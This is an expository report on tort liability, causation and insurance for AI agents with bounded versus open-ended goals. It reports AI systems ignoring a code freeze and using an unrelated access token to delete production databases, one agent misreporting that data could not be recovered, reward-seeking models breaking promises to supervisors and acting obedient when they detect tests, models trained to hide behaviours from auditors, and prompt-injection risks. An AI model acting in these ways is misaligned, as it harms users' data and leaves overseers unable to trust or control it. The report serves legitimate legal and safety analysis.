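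The firm would have to show that these limits worked in practice. If the clerk approved 400 letters in an eight-hour day, the clerk had an average of 72 seconds for each, which may not be enough to check whether somebody has paid. Records of when the clerk opened and approved each letter would be better evidence than a written policy of human review. The court would also need to know whether anybody had temporarily allowed the agent to send letters by itself.

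### A chain of bounded agents with an unlimited target

Suppose instead that the firm divides the work. One agent lists the unpaid invoices, and another sends up to three reminders for each and then stops. A scheduling program puts every unpaid invoice back on the list each week, for as long as collecting brings in more money than it costs. A court that read each agent's prompt separately would find only bounded goals, even though a customer who disputes a bill could receive 156 reminders in a year.

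The unlimited target is in the scheduling rule, which may be ordinary software that nobody thinks of as part of the agent. This is a good reason to define the goal by what the whole system does. Otherwise a firm could avoid any rule about open-ended agents by dividing the job into small tasks that restart each other.

Mukherjee and Chang consider a more difficult example, in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. To write it, CreatorBot creates many other agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and general, and none of the agents can be sued. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, with an arrow for each instruction or act of creation. Each arrow would have a weight, such as light, moderate or heavy, to show its legal significance.

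In the invoice chain, the heaviest arrow would probably start from the manager who approved the weekly relisting. The weights are a matter of judgement, so two experts could agree on every arrow but disagree about which are heavy. Still, the graph could help the victim's lawyer decide which records to request, especially the scheduler's rules and the log of what created each task. If an agent had set up the relisting by itself, the case would depend more on whether the firm should have noticed.

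### A bounded instruction to a model that seeks a high score

Suppose the firm gave the agent a bounded instruction and meant it, but the agent kept pressing customers for payment after 60 days. The model may have learned in training to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Højmark and colleagues call a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like an obedient model.

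To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and another copy on documents in which it rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

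This is good evidence about what influenced the model, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. But it would be hard to use in the invoice case, because an expert would need permission and the technical means to train copies of the exact model the firm used. For most commercial models, only the developer can provide these. The researchers also say that a model may seek reward in some kinds of task and not in others, so a result from coding tests would not prove much about debt collection.

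The model's written reasoning is easier to obtain because it is part of the trace, the record of an agent's messages and tool calls during a task. But a court that relied on it would miss some cases. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Telling a model what the grader wants and watching its response can also mislead, because some models recognise the test and choose the answer that makes them look obedient.

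If the model ignored a clear limit, the firm has a good defence to negligence unless it had seen the agent do this before. The victim might do better to sue the developer for releasing a model with this tendency. The firm's defence would be much weaker if the score came from its own dashboard, because the firm would then have given the agent two conflicting instructions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

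*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to achieve it. The researchers tested each model on subtasks to estimate what it could do, then measured how fully it used those abilities on a larger task. This distinction would matter in court, because a debt-collection agent that stops after 60 days may have respected its limit or may have failed to find another way to collect. However, the measure assumes that the researchers already know the goal, and a model could score highly whether its goal was bounded or open-ended.

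Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals" to such systems. They studied a small OpenAI model as it moved through simple grid maps to a marked square. In some maps the agent needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. In others the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those mistakes might conclude that the agent's goal was to collect keys.

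The researchers also used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the agent's surroundings, including the location of the target, and some of its planned moves. However, the researchers had chosen the target themselves and knew what to look for. Finding an unknown goal in an agent that writes letters to thousands of customers would be much harder. Boddy and Joseph proposed similar probes to measure how persistently an agent pursues its goals but had not yet tested them.

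### Audits that look for hidden objectives

Auditing research comes closer to what a court would need, because the auditor does not know the answer in advance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and steering users towards emotional attachment. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

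The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best additional tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. For the models whose training made them hardest to audit, its average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Human teams did better in an earlier exercise, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, where three of four found a single model's hidden objective.

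These figures may understate what an expert could do in a lawsuit. The investigator had to work out which of very many possible behaviours to look for, whereas a victim's expert would already suspect that the agent gave too much weight to recovering cash. The researchers found that checking a suspicion is easier than forming one. But the figures may also overstate what an expert could do, because the researchers deliberately gave each model one fairly narrow behaviour. They warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems developed during ordinary training.

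Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, got more information from 14 of these secretive models by training a second model, the student, to imitate each one's answers to everyday questions. The student often picked up the hidden behaviour but was worse at concealing it. When asked directly about hidden goals, the students disclosed the behaviour in an average of 65% of answers at their most revealing stage of training, compared with 22% for the originals. The method worked much less well when the student was a smaller model with a different starting point. Prasanna and colleagues therefore recommend using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student, but usually only the developer has one.

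False alarms are a serious problem for this kind of evidence. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated the process with an original that had no hidden behaviour, the student appeared to admit to each of 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. But it appeared to admit to self-promotion in up to 16.5% of answers, because a model pressed to name a goal often invented one about maximising user engagement or promoting its developer. Some of the auditing tools in AuditBench also led models to claim faults they did not have. An expert who asked the invoicing agent for its secret goal might similarly get a false confession to an open-ended goal.

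A simple calculation shows how misleading one answer could be. Students of the self-promoting model disclosed the behaviour in 97% of answers. If 5% of models had this behaviour, and an expert asked one model once and got a confession, the probability that the confession was true would be:

(0.05 × 0.97) / (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.165) ≈ 24%

A civil court normally requires a fact to be more likely than not, so this answer would not be enough. Asking many times would help a great deal, because 97 confessions in 100 answers is far more than the 16 or 17 expected from a similar model without the behaviour. But the expert would know that lower figure only from having tested such a model.

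These methods could support a case already backed by documents and a pattern of losses. They are not ready to prove an agent's goal on their own, and an audit that finds no hidden goal is poor evidence that the model has none.

### The incentive not to keep or seek evidence

The defendant holds much of the best evidence. Suppose a court that learns of the instruction to maximise cash is certain to call it careless. Suppose also that victims have a 90% chance of proving the firm gave that instruction if it keeps its prompts and logs, and a 40% chance if it does not.

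| | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps records | $100,000 | $76,000 |
| Firm keeps no records | $100,000 | $106,000 |

The firm's most profitable choice is to use the open-ended agent and keep no records. In that case, liability worsens the evidence without making the agent safer. American courts can penalise a party for destroying records when it should expect a lawsuit, but this deters a firm less if it never recorded its prompts.

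Developers have a similar reason to avoid testing their models, since the results could show that they knew of a danger. Ramakrishnan adds that such evidence can help a plaintiff prove causation and win punitive damages. Regulators often require companies in other dangerous industries to test their products. California and New York have passed laws requiring the most advanced developers to adopt safety protocols, but Ramakrishnan thinks the pressure on AI companies to investigate is still too weak.

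Records and tests can also help a defendant. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicide. The company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. A firm with a bounded agent may want to keep its prompts to prove that it set a limit. Firms whose records would look worst therefore have the strongest incentive to hide evidence.

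Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Victims would not need to prove what the invoicing firm had instructed, so the firm would gain nothing by hiding it. But the firm could still gain by not recording which letters the agent had sent. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer instead provides access through its own servers, it can log how people use the model, and a victim of a cyberattack may be able to show that the attacker used it. Publishing the weights is riskier for the public but makes the attack harder to trace. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a court may call the riskier release careless, but strict liability removes that reason for caution.

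Courts could reduce the incentive by presuming that an agent had an open-ended goal if the firm cannot produce its instructions. On the figures above, the open-ended agent would then be worth $70,000 without records and $76,000 with them. A firm with a bounded agent would also want to keep records, because without them it would have to pay for the agent's $10,000 of harm. The presumption would be harsh on a small business that lost its logs by accident, so courts might let such a firm prove its instructions in other ways.

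Such a presumption would not make a developer run tests it would rather avoid. For that, Ramakrishnan favours regulation that gives government bodies or neutral outside experts the power to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

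## Proving that the open-ended goal caused the damage

Suppose a victim proves that the invoicing firm told its agent to maximise cash, and a court agrees that this was careless. The victim must still show that the careless part of the firm's conduct caused the loss. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation". For example, a speeding driver who hits a child has caused the injury, but the speeding did not cause it if the child ran out so suddenly that a driver at the legal speed would have hit the child too.

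For an agent's goal, the requirement means asking whether the same agent, with the same permissions but a bounded goal, would have done the same harm. The answer is clearly no for a false threat sent on day 90, because the bounded agent stops after 60 days. It is fairly clearly yes for a mistaken demand sent on day 5 to someone whose payment the firm forgot to record, because the bounded agent would have used the same records and probably made the same mistake.

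In many other cases a court would have only averages. Suppose the open-ended agent costs 600 people $100 each in a year, and the bounded agent would have harmed 100 of them, but nobody can tell which 100. The probability that the goal caused a particular victim's loss is:

(600 − 100) / 600 ≈ 83%

A court that accepted this kind of evidence would find for all 600 victims, and the firm would pay for some harm that would have happened anyway. If the bounded agent would have harmed 350 of them, the probability that the open-ended goal caused any given victim's loss falls to 42%, and all 600 lose their cases, although the goal caused 250 of the losses. A victim with only averages as evidence can therefore win only if the open-ended goal at least doubles the risk. A firm could escape liability even when its choice of goal was clearly careless, for instance if the bounded agent would have prevented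 $25,000 of harm and reduced earnings by $10,000.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze on all changes, and after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it himself.

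Lemkin had asked the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. That task has an end, and a freeze is about as strict a limit as an instruction can set. A more modest goal would probably not have helped, because the agent ignored the limit it already had. It ran the command in error, and the command reached live data because the agent's permissions allowed it. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving recovery and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent said it had panicked after seeing empty results, but this is weak evidence of the cause, especially since it had just been wrong about recovery.

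PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the database.

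Railway later recovered the data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens, but they agree that the token the agent used allowed far more than the job required. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used had no delay until Railway added one after the incident.

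This agent's task was bounded too. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, so it may have believed it was staying within its scope. A plaintiff could reply that PocketOS had left the agent free to choose its own methods, and that an instruction to stop and report any login problem would have saved the data. But the agent already had a rule against running destructive commands unless someone requested them, and it broke that rule.

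| Change | Would it have prevented the Replit loss? | Would it have prevented the PocketOS loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer end point for the task | Probably not | Probably not |
| An instruction to stop and report problems | Probably not | Possibly |
| No access to live data | Yes | Yes |

Error and permissions explain both losses better than the goal does. A company that expected to pay for such losses would protect itself more by limiting what the agent's access tokens permit and delaying deletions than by giving the agent a more modest goal, so liability would give it an incentive to tighten access.

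Coding accidents are weak evidence of how often open-ended goals cause harm, because coding jobs usually have an end point, so most of these accidents will involve bounded agents. An open-ended goal is a more plausible cause when an invoice agent threatens a customer with a lawsuit, since the threat is a way to get more money.

### Running the task again

A trace can show which action did the damage without showing which instruction led to it. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose scoring every action in a trace on features such as how irreversible it is and how far the loss can be attributed to it. Their attribution score depends on the action and its type, so a deletion would get the same score whether the agent's goal was bounded or open-ended.

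An expert could test the effect of the goal by restoring a copy of the system and running the task again with a bounded instruction, using the same model and tools. One run would prove little, because a model's outputs vary and the original instruction might also have caused no harm the second time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents' consistency and predictability are improving more slowly than their capabilities. The expert would therefore need many runs with each instruction.

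Suppose the invoice agent sends a false threat in 30 of 100 runs with the original instruction and in 6 of 100 with the bounded one. By the earlier formula, the probability that the open-ended goal caused a given threat is (30 − 6) / 30, or 80%, which would be good evidence for the victim. If the counts were only 3 and 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rare accidents are much harder to study. If an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that 100 runs would include no deletion. The expert would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

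Replaying the task could show that the open-ended goal raised the risk, but it could not show what would have happened that day without the goal. The developer may have withdrawn the model, and simulated customers may not reply as the real ones did. The agent might also recognise the test and behave better. Starting the replay just before the harmful action keeps the earlier events the same, but misses any effect the goal had on them. Starting from the beginning includes that effect, but the runs may soon differ greatly from what happened.

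The result also depends on how the bounded instruction is worded, so a lawyer could try ten versions and show the court only the one that best supported their case. Courts could reduce this problem by making both sides agree in advance on the wording and the number of runs.

### Whether opaque models make the proof too hard

Weil expects that victims will usually be able to identify which AI system harmed them. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he contrasts AI with climate change, where tracing a particular harm to a particular emission is extremely difficult. He is much less optimistic about tracing harm to a careless decision. He argues that under existing Rhode Island law, the victims of an agent that turned to phishing would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that this may be impossible.

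Ramakrishnan illustrates Weil's concern with a developer that carelessly skips safety tests before releasing a model, which then gives someone dangerous advice. The victim must show that the tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard that worked. This is difficult when nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise warns that AI's complexity can obscure the facts so much that a plaintiff cannot meet the burden of proof. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to connect the harm to the agent.

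Victims can prove causation somewhat more easily against the invoicing firm than against the developer. An expert can change the firm's instruction and rerun the agent without understanding the model, but it is much harder to work out what a developer would have done after tests it never ran. However, someone who lost $100 will not pay an expert to run the agent 200 times.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rule would defeat a class of plausible claims. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, the victim can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning. Many courts therefore presume that the victim would have obeyed one, a rule known as the "heeding presumption".

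In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi stated a broader rule. If an act is negligent because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the Supreme Court of California went further and made the defendant disprove causation, partly because of how culpable the defendant was. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. He suspects that under strict liability, judges would either do something similar without admitting it or dismiss more cases for lack of causation.

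Under *Zuchowicz*, if a court found the invoicing firm's instruction careless because it made false threats more likely, a jury could infer that the instruction had caused the false threat the victim received. A court might also adapt the heeding presumption and assume that the agent would have obeyed a stopping point if given one. To rebut this, the firm would have to show that its agent often ignored limits, but that evidence would reflect badly on the firm because it had kept using the agent.

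These rules help claims about permissions just as much. PocketOS's token was risky because it could allow an accidental deletion, so *Zuchowicz* fits that claim closely. The adapted heeding presumption would be weak in the Replit case because the agent had already disobeyed a freeze. Ramakrishnan is probably right that opacity will not defeat most strong negligence claims, but relaxed proof does not give companies a special reason to choose bounded goals. *Acting with AI* proposes another way to relax proof. Inadequate or selectively kept logs would count as evidence of a design defect and could shift the burden of proof to the party best able to preserve the trace.

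### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Under the new Product Liability Directive, whether a product is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Mondaq explains, but the directive gives them more help than most American courts would. Once a claim is "plausible", a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link.

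Another presumption applies when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

Suppose the debt-collection agent wrongly switches off a family's freezer. The family could ask the developer for the built-in goal, the trace and any test results, and describe the defect as a tendency to switch off the freezers of customers who have paid. Food typically spoils when a freezer is switched off, so the court would presume causation without deciding whether the goal, the permissions or an error was responsible. The developer would have much the same incentive as under strict liability, and could respond by removing the remote switch. The presumption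 would be less useful if the family called the open-ended goal itself the defect, because spoiled food is not a typical result of telling an agent to maximise cash.

The disclosure duty and presumptions apply to claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so they may not help against a firm that set the agent's goal itself. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, but giving an agent an ordinary task probably doesn't modify it. PocketOS could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission to clarify the presumptions because countries may interpret them differently.

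### Several companies and a fraudster

Four companies contributed to the PocketOS loss. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway allowed an immediate deletion, and PocketOS kept the token where the agent could find it. Several of these actions may count as legal causes, since changing any one might have prevented the loss. Many American courts would divide the damages by fault, as the jury did between Tesla and the driver. A contract may change who finally pays, and Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for their customers' consequential losses.

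Dividing fault can remove the deployer's incentive to choose a bounded agent. Suppose a court is certain to find the invoicing firm's instruction careless but makes the firm pay only 30% of the $60,000 of harm. The firm then keeps $112,000 with the open-ended agent and $100,000 with the bounded one. Some states let victims collect the full amount from any one defendant in some cases, which restores the incentive if the firm cannot recover the rest from the others.

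Outside content can also be a cause of the harm. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a fraudster might email the agent hidden text claiming that 50 strangers owe the firm money. A bounded agent that kept to its list of accounts would ignore the claim, but an agent told to maximise cash would have a reason to pursue the strangers. The open-ended goal could therefore be a cause of the harm even though the fraudster's email triggered it.

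The firm might argue that the fraudster's act relieves it of liability. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a defendant is generally not responsible for a third party's unforeseeable, independent act. But prompt injection is a well-known risk. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, if a defendant's conduct was negligent because it made a crime likely, that crime does not excuse the defendant. The firm would have a better defence if it could show that the same email also fooled the bounded agent.

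## What insurers ask, exclude and require

The example so far has assumed that the invoicing firm pays any damages itself. Many firms have liability insurance that would cover most of the damages, but an insurer can refuse to cover an agent or cover it only on certain conditions. If those conditions favoured agents with stopping points, insurance could push firms towards bounded agents even where courts never examine the goal.

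### Why insurers are ending silent cover

Most business policies cover kinds of loss, such as injuries or damaged property, without listing the tools that might cause them. An older policy may therefore pay when an AI agent switches off the wrong customer's freezer, even though the insurer didn't consider agents when setting the premium. Insurers call this silent cover because the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026.

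Suppose the invoicing firm is liable for all the harm its agent causes, and one policy covers every kind of harm in the example. The insurer set the premium at $20,000 a year before the firm used agents. It can expect to pay $10,000 a year in claims if the firm uses the bounded agent, and $60,000 if the firm uses the open-ended one. With the open-ended agent, the insurer can expect to lose $40,000 a year before expenses, and it may not know why, because its records do not separate AI claims from others. Trout and colleagues add that silent cover makes legal disputes more likely, and that insurers learn little about AI losses when the claims are scattered across many kinds of policy.

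Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares insurers' exposure to AI losses with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when standard policies were paying for hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and creating a separate market for cyber insurance. Lyons expects the same pattern with AI, but faster, partly because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims before anyone notices.

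### The ISO exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional endorsements (additions to a policy) that exclude generative AI. The table follows Verisk's description of them, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

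| Form | Part of the policy | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 47 would therefore remove cover for the spoiled food, and for a defamation claim if the agent falsely told a customer's bank that the customer had defaulted. CG 40 48 would remove cover only for the defamation claim. Neither form makes much difference to people who paid mistaken demands, because their losses are purely financial and general liability policies usually don't cover such losses anyway.

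The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues point out that this groups agents with much simpler systems that produce text and wait for the next request. It also groups the bounded invoice agent with the open-ended one. A firm that wanted to keep its cover would have to replace both with ordinary software, such as a program that sends fixed reminders on fixed dates.

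The words "arising out of" also help the insurer. Many American courts interpret them broadly in insurance policies, so a loose causal connection is enough. A victim may have to prove that the open-ended goal caused the loss, but the insurer would probably need to show only that the loss came from the agent's work. Lyons expects disputes over how much the new exclusions cover.

Evidence on how widely insurers use these forms is indirect. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, which she thinks is a prelude to adopting them. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed AI exclusions of their own, and that regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. These filings show that insurers want the option of excluding AI, but an insurer with an approved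 form may add it to every policy, to a few risky ones or to none, so the filings don't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

### Cyber insurance and agents that act without a hacker

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. Reporters had asked them about coverage after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover, and MSIG USA's head of cyber for North America said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording.

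Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss without one. In an example from Claims Journal, an agent with permission to repair a company's network exploits a weakness on its own initiative, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. There is no hacker, and the agent may have had permission to be there. The head of Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, said that cyber policies would cover some losses caused by agents but that cases like this are harder. Some insurers may also treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as outside cyber insurance.

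When the PocketOS agent deleted a database using a token it had found in an unrelated file, the company could at least argue that the access was unauthorised. But an invoice agent that sends false threats from the firm's email account is using access the firm gave it. Cyber insurance therefore seems more likely to cover accidents caused by badly controlled permissions than harm an agent does by pursuing an open-ended goal with its approved tools.

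Other kinds of policy are becoming stricter. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes "absolute" exclusions, which rule out claims arising from any use of AI, in policies that cover company directors or claims by employees. Some insurers that cover technology companies' professional mistakes now refuse to cover AI outputs, while others have added explicit cover for listed AI risks. A lawsuit over one false threat could fall under different policies depending on whether the victim alleges defamation, misrepresentation or a software failure, and each policy may have its own exclusion.

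Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an obvious AI exclusion. Fenwick warns that they may change a definition, an application question or a standard form, and that the policyholder may discover the effect only when it makes a claim.

### The AI policies on sale

A business that loses silent cover can try to buy explicit cover. Trout and colleagues describe both additions to existing policies, often with a lower limit for AI losses, and stand-alone AI policies. The stand-alone policies cover risks such as false outputs, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. According to Claims Journal, companies offering targeted AI cover include Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL.

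Trout and colleagues call these policies expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow, but quote no premiums. They cite a survey in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated generative AI cover. The limits are a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest companies will want, but $50 million would easily cover even the invoicing firm's rare $6 million loss. The scope of the cover is more likely to be a problem for the firm. A policy against false outputs would probably pay out if the model invented a court order, but it might not if the agent made oppressive but accurate demands because the firm had told it to maximise cash.

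Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model for now, because three developers supply most of the market and one fault could affect many policyholders. They acknowledge that without good logs, an insurer often cannot tell a model's mistake from a customer's faulty set-up. Such an exclusion could give the invoicing firm a reason to blame the model when a victim sues over a false threat, but to blame its own instruction when it asks its insurer to pay.

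### What an underwriter would ask

Trout and colleagues list questions that underwriters may need to ask about an agent. The list is a proposal and not any one insurer's application form, but employees of QBE and Generali were among the report's contributors. The questions about the system itself are, in substance:

- Does it deal with customers or work only inside the company?
- How autonomous is it? Does it recommend actions or carry them out, and how much do people oversee it?
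- Does it work alone or with other agents?
- Does it handle text, code, images, voice or tools?
- How open-ended is the use case?
- How large or complex is the change from its inputs to its outputs?

Underwriters would also ask who manages AI risk at the company and what authority, knowledge of AI and track record those people have. Their questions about controls would cover the agent's access settings, input and output filters, training data, monitoring tools, cybersecurity and the company's ability to reverse a change. They might ask for test results, incident logs, near-miss reports and incident response plans. They might also ask how the agent hands work to people, how often people overrule it, and whether the company tells users that they are dealing with AI.

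The question about open-ended use comes closest to distinguishing bounded from open-ended agents, but an underwriter who relied on it could misclassify some agents. A customer-service agent that answers any question has a very open-ended use, yet each conversation can end when the customer has an answer. The open-ended invoice agent only collects debts, which is a narrow use, but its goal is unlimited. To tell the two invoice agents apart, an underwriter would have to ask what result the agent is trying to achieve and when it stops.

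Answers on a form can also be mistaken or dishonest, and they go out of date quickly. So Trout and colleagues want insurers to add regular technical tests. These include running the system under realistic conditions to see how often it fails, attacking it to see how badly it can fail, and introducing faults into groups of agents to see whether they spread. Realistic tests could favour bounded agents even if the insurer never asks about goals. If the insurer tested the invoice agent with its actual instruction and simulated debtors, the open-ended version would probably send more false threats.

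### The rule of two

One of the proposed questions is whether the people managing an agent know the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have permission to do no more than two of the following:

1. process input from untrusted sources;
2. access private data;
3. communicate with the outside world or make important changes inside the company.

The rule defends against prompt injection. An agent with all three permissions could read an attacker's hidden instructions, find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one permission prevents this attack.

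The invoice agent breaks the rule if it reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and sends demands. The firm could comply by stopping it from reading emails, but the agent would then miss messages from people who say they have already paid, and might send more mistaken demands. Having a clerk check and send the letters would be safer, because the agent could no longer contact anyone directly. However, the rule applies in the same way to both versions of the task, so a firm can comply with it and still tell the agent to maximise cash.

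### Sorting the conditions in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the lead author of Trout and colleagues' report. In July 2026 AIUC sent the standard's text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, with its *Response to Consultation*. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent at regular intervals and decides whether to issue a certificate. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in companies buying this kind of assurance.

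The standard is not an insurance policy, but Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward companies that meet a robust standard. They also recommend that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, consider making some standards a minimum condition of cover. The standard's July 2026 release has 51 active requirements, each with a code. The table sorts them by what each mainly limits or demands, though some could reasonably go in a different row.

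| Main subject | Number | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | Prevent out-of-scope outputs (C004) |
| Permissions | 3 | Limit data access (A003), unauthorised actions (B006) and unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| Human approval or intervention | 2 | Human review of risky outputs (C007), ways to pause or redirect the agent (C009) |
| Logging and monitoring | 4 | B002, C008, E009, E015 |
| Testing | 7 | B001, C002, C010, C011, C012, D002, D004 |
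| Content, data and misuse | 16 | For example, preventing deceptive outputs and leaks of personal data |
| Security and organisation | 18 | For example, plans for failures and checks on suppliers |

Only one requirement concerns the agent's goal, and it covers the goal's scope. AIUC's examples of out-of-scope outputs are political discussion and healthcare advice, so this requirement would stop the invoice agent from giving medical opinions but not from pursuing a debt indefinitely. The goal is not required to have an end point or a level of success that counts as enough.

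The requirements on permissions are much more specific. Under D003, a company should restrict an agent to approved tools, limit how often it uses them, cap its transactions and log what it does. Under A003, the company should give the agent only the data relevant to its task. These controls address the kind of mistake behind the PocketOS loss. But under D003 a company "may", rather than should, add human approval of sensitive actions, and AIUC describes both requirements in the human-approval row as optional. An agent could therefore be certified even if nobody approves its letters.

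Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, explains that the requirements a company must meet depend on what its agent can do. An agent that only writes text faces fewer requirements than one that also runs code. The two invoice agents have the same abilities, so they would face the same requirements whatever goals the firm gave them.

A stated limit could even make certification slightly harder. The standard requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent's tool calls go beyond their intended scope. A reminder on day 65 would be a failure for an agent told to stop after 60 days, but not for one told to keep collecting. The firm sets the scope, so testers have fewer violations to find when the instruction is vague or ambitious.

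Other parts of the standard could still affect the choice of goal. Under AIUC-1, a company should name a person to approve "material changes to the meta prompt", the agent's standing instructions. At the invoicing firm, a change from "stop after 60 days" to "maximise cash recovered" would need that person's approval, although AIUC-1 gives them no reason to refuse. AIUC also suggests that financial institutions define an "operating envelope" for each important use of AI, which would record its authorised goals without limiting what they can be, and reconsider their approval if a change takes the system outside it.

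Good records may matter more. Under E015, a company should log an agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs, which would normally include the instruction to maximise cash. Victims could prove the instruction more easily if a court ordered the firm to disclose its logs. But a full record of how agents delegate work to one another is optional, so a certified firm might not have recorded what kept putting unpaid invoices back on its agents' lists.

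### Whether these terms favour bounded agents

Insurers' conditions favour agents with narrow permissions and good records more clearly than they favour agents with bounded goals. This makes commercial sense because insurers want smaller claims and can verify a limit on tools or a check by a clerk more easily than a goal. Such controls may also cost the customer less.

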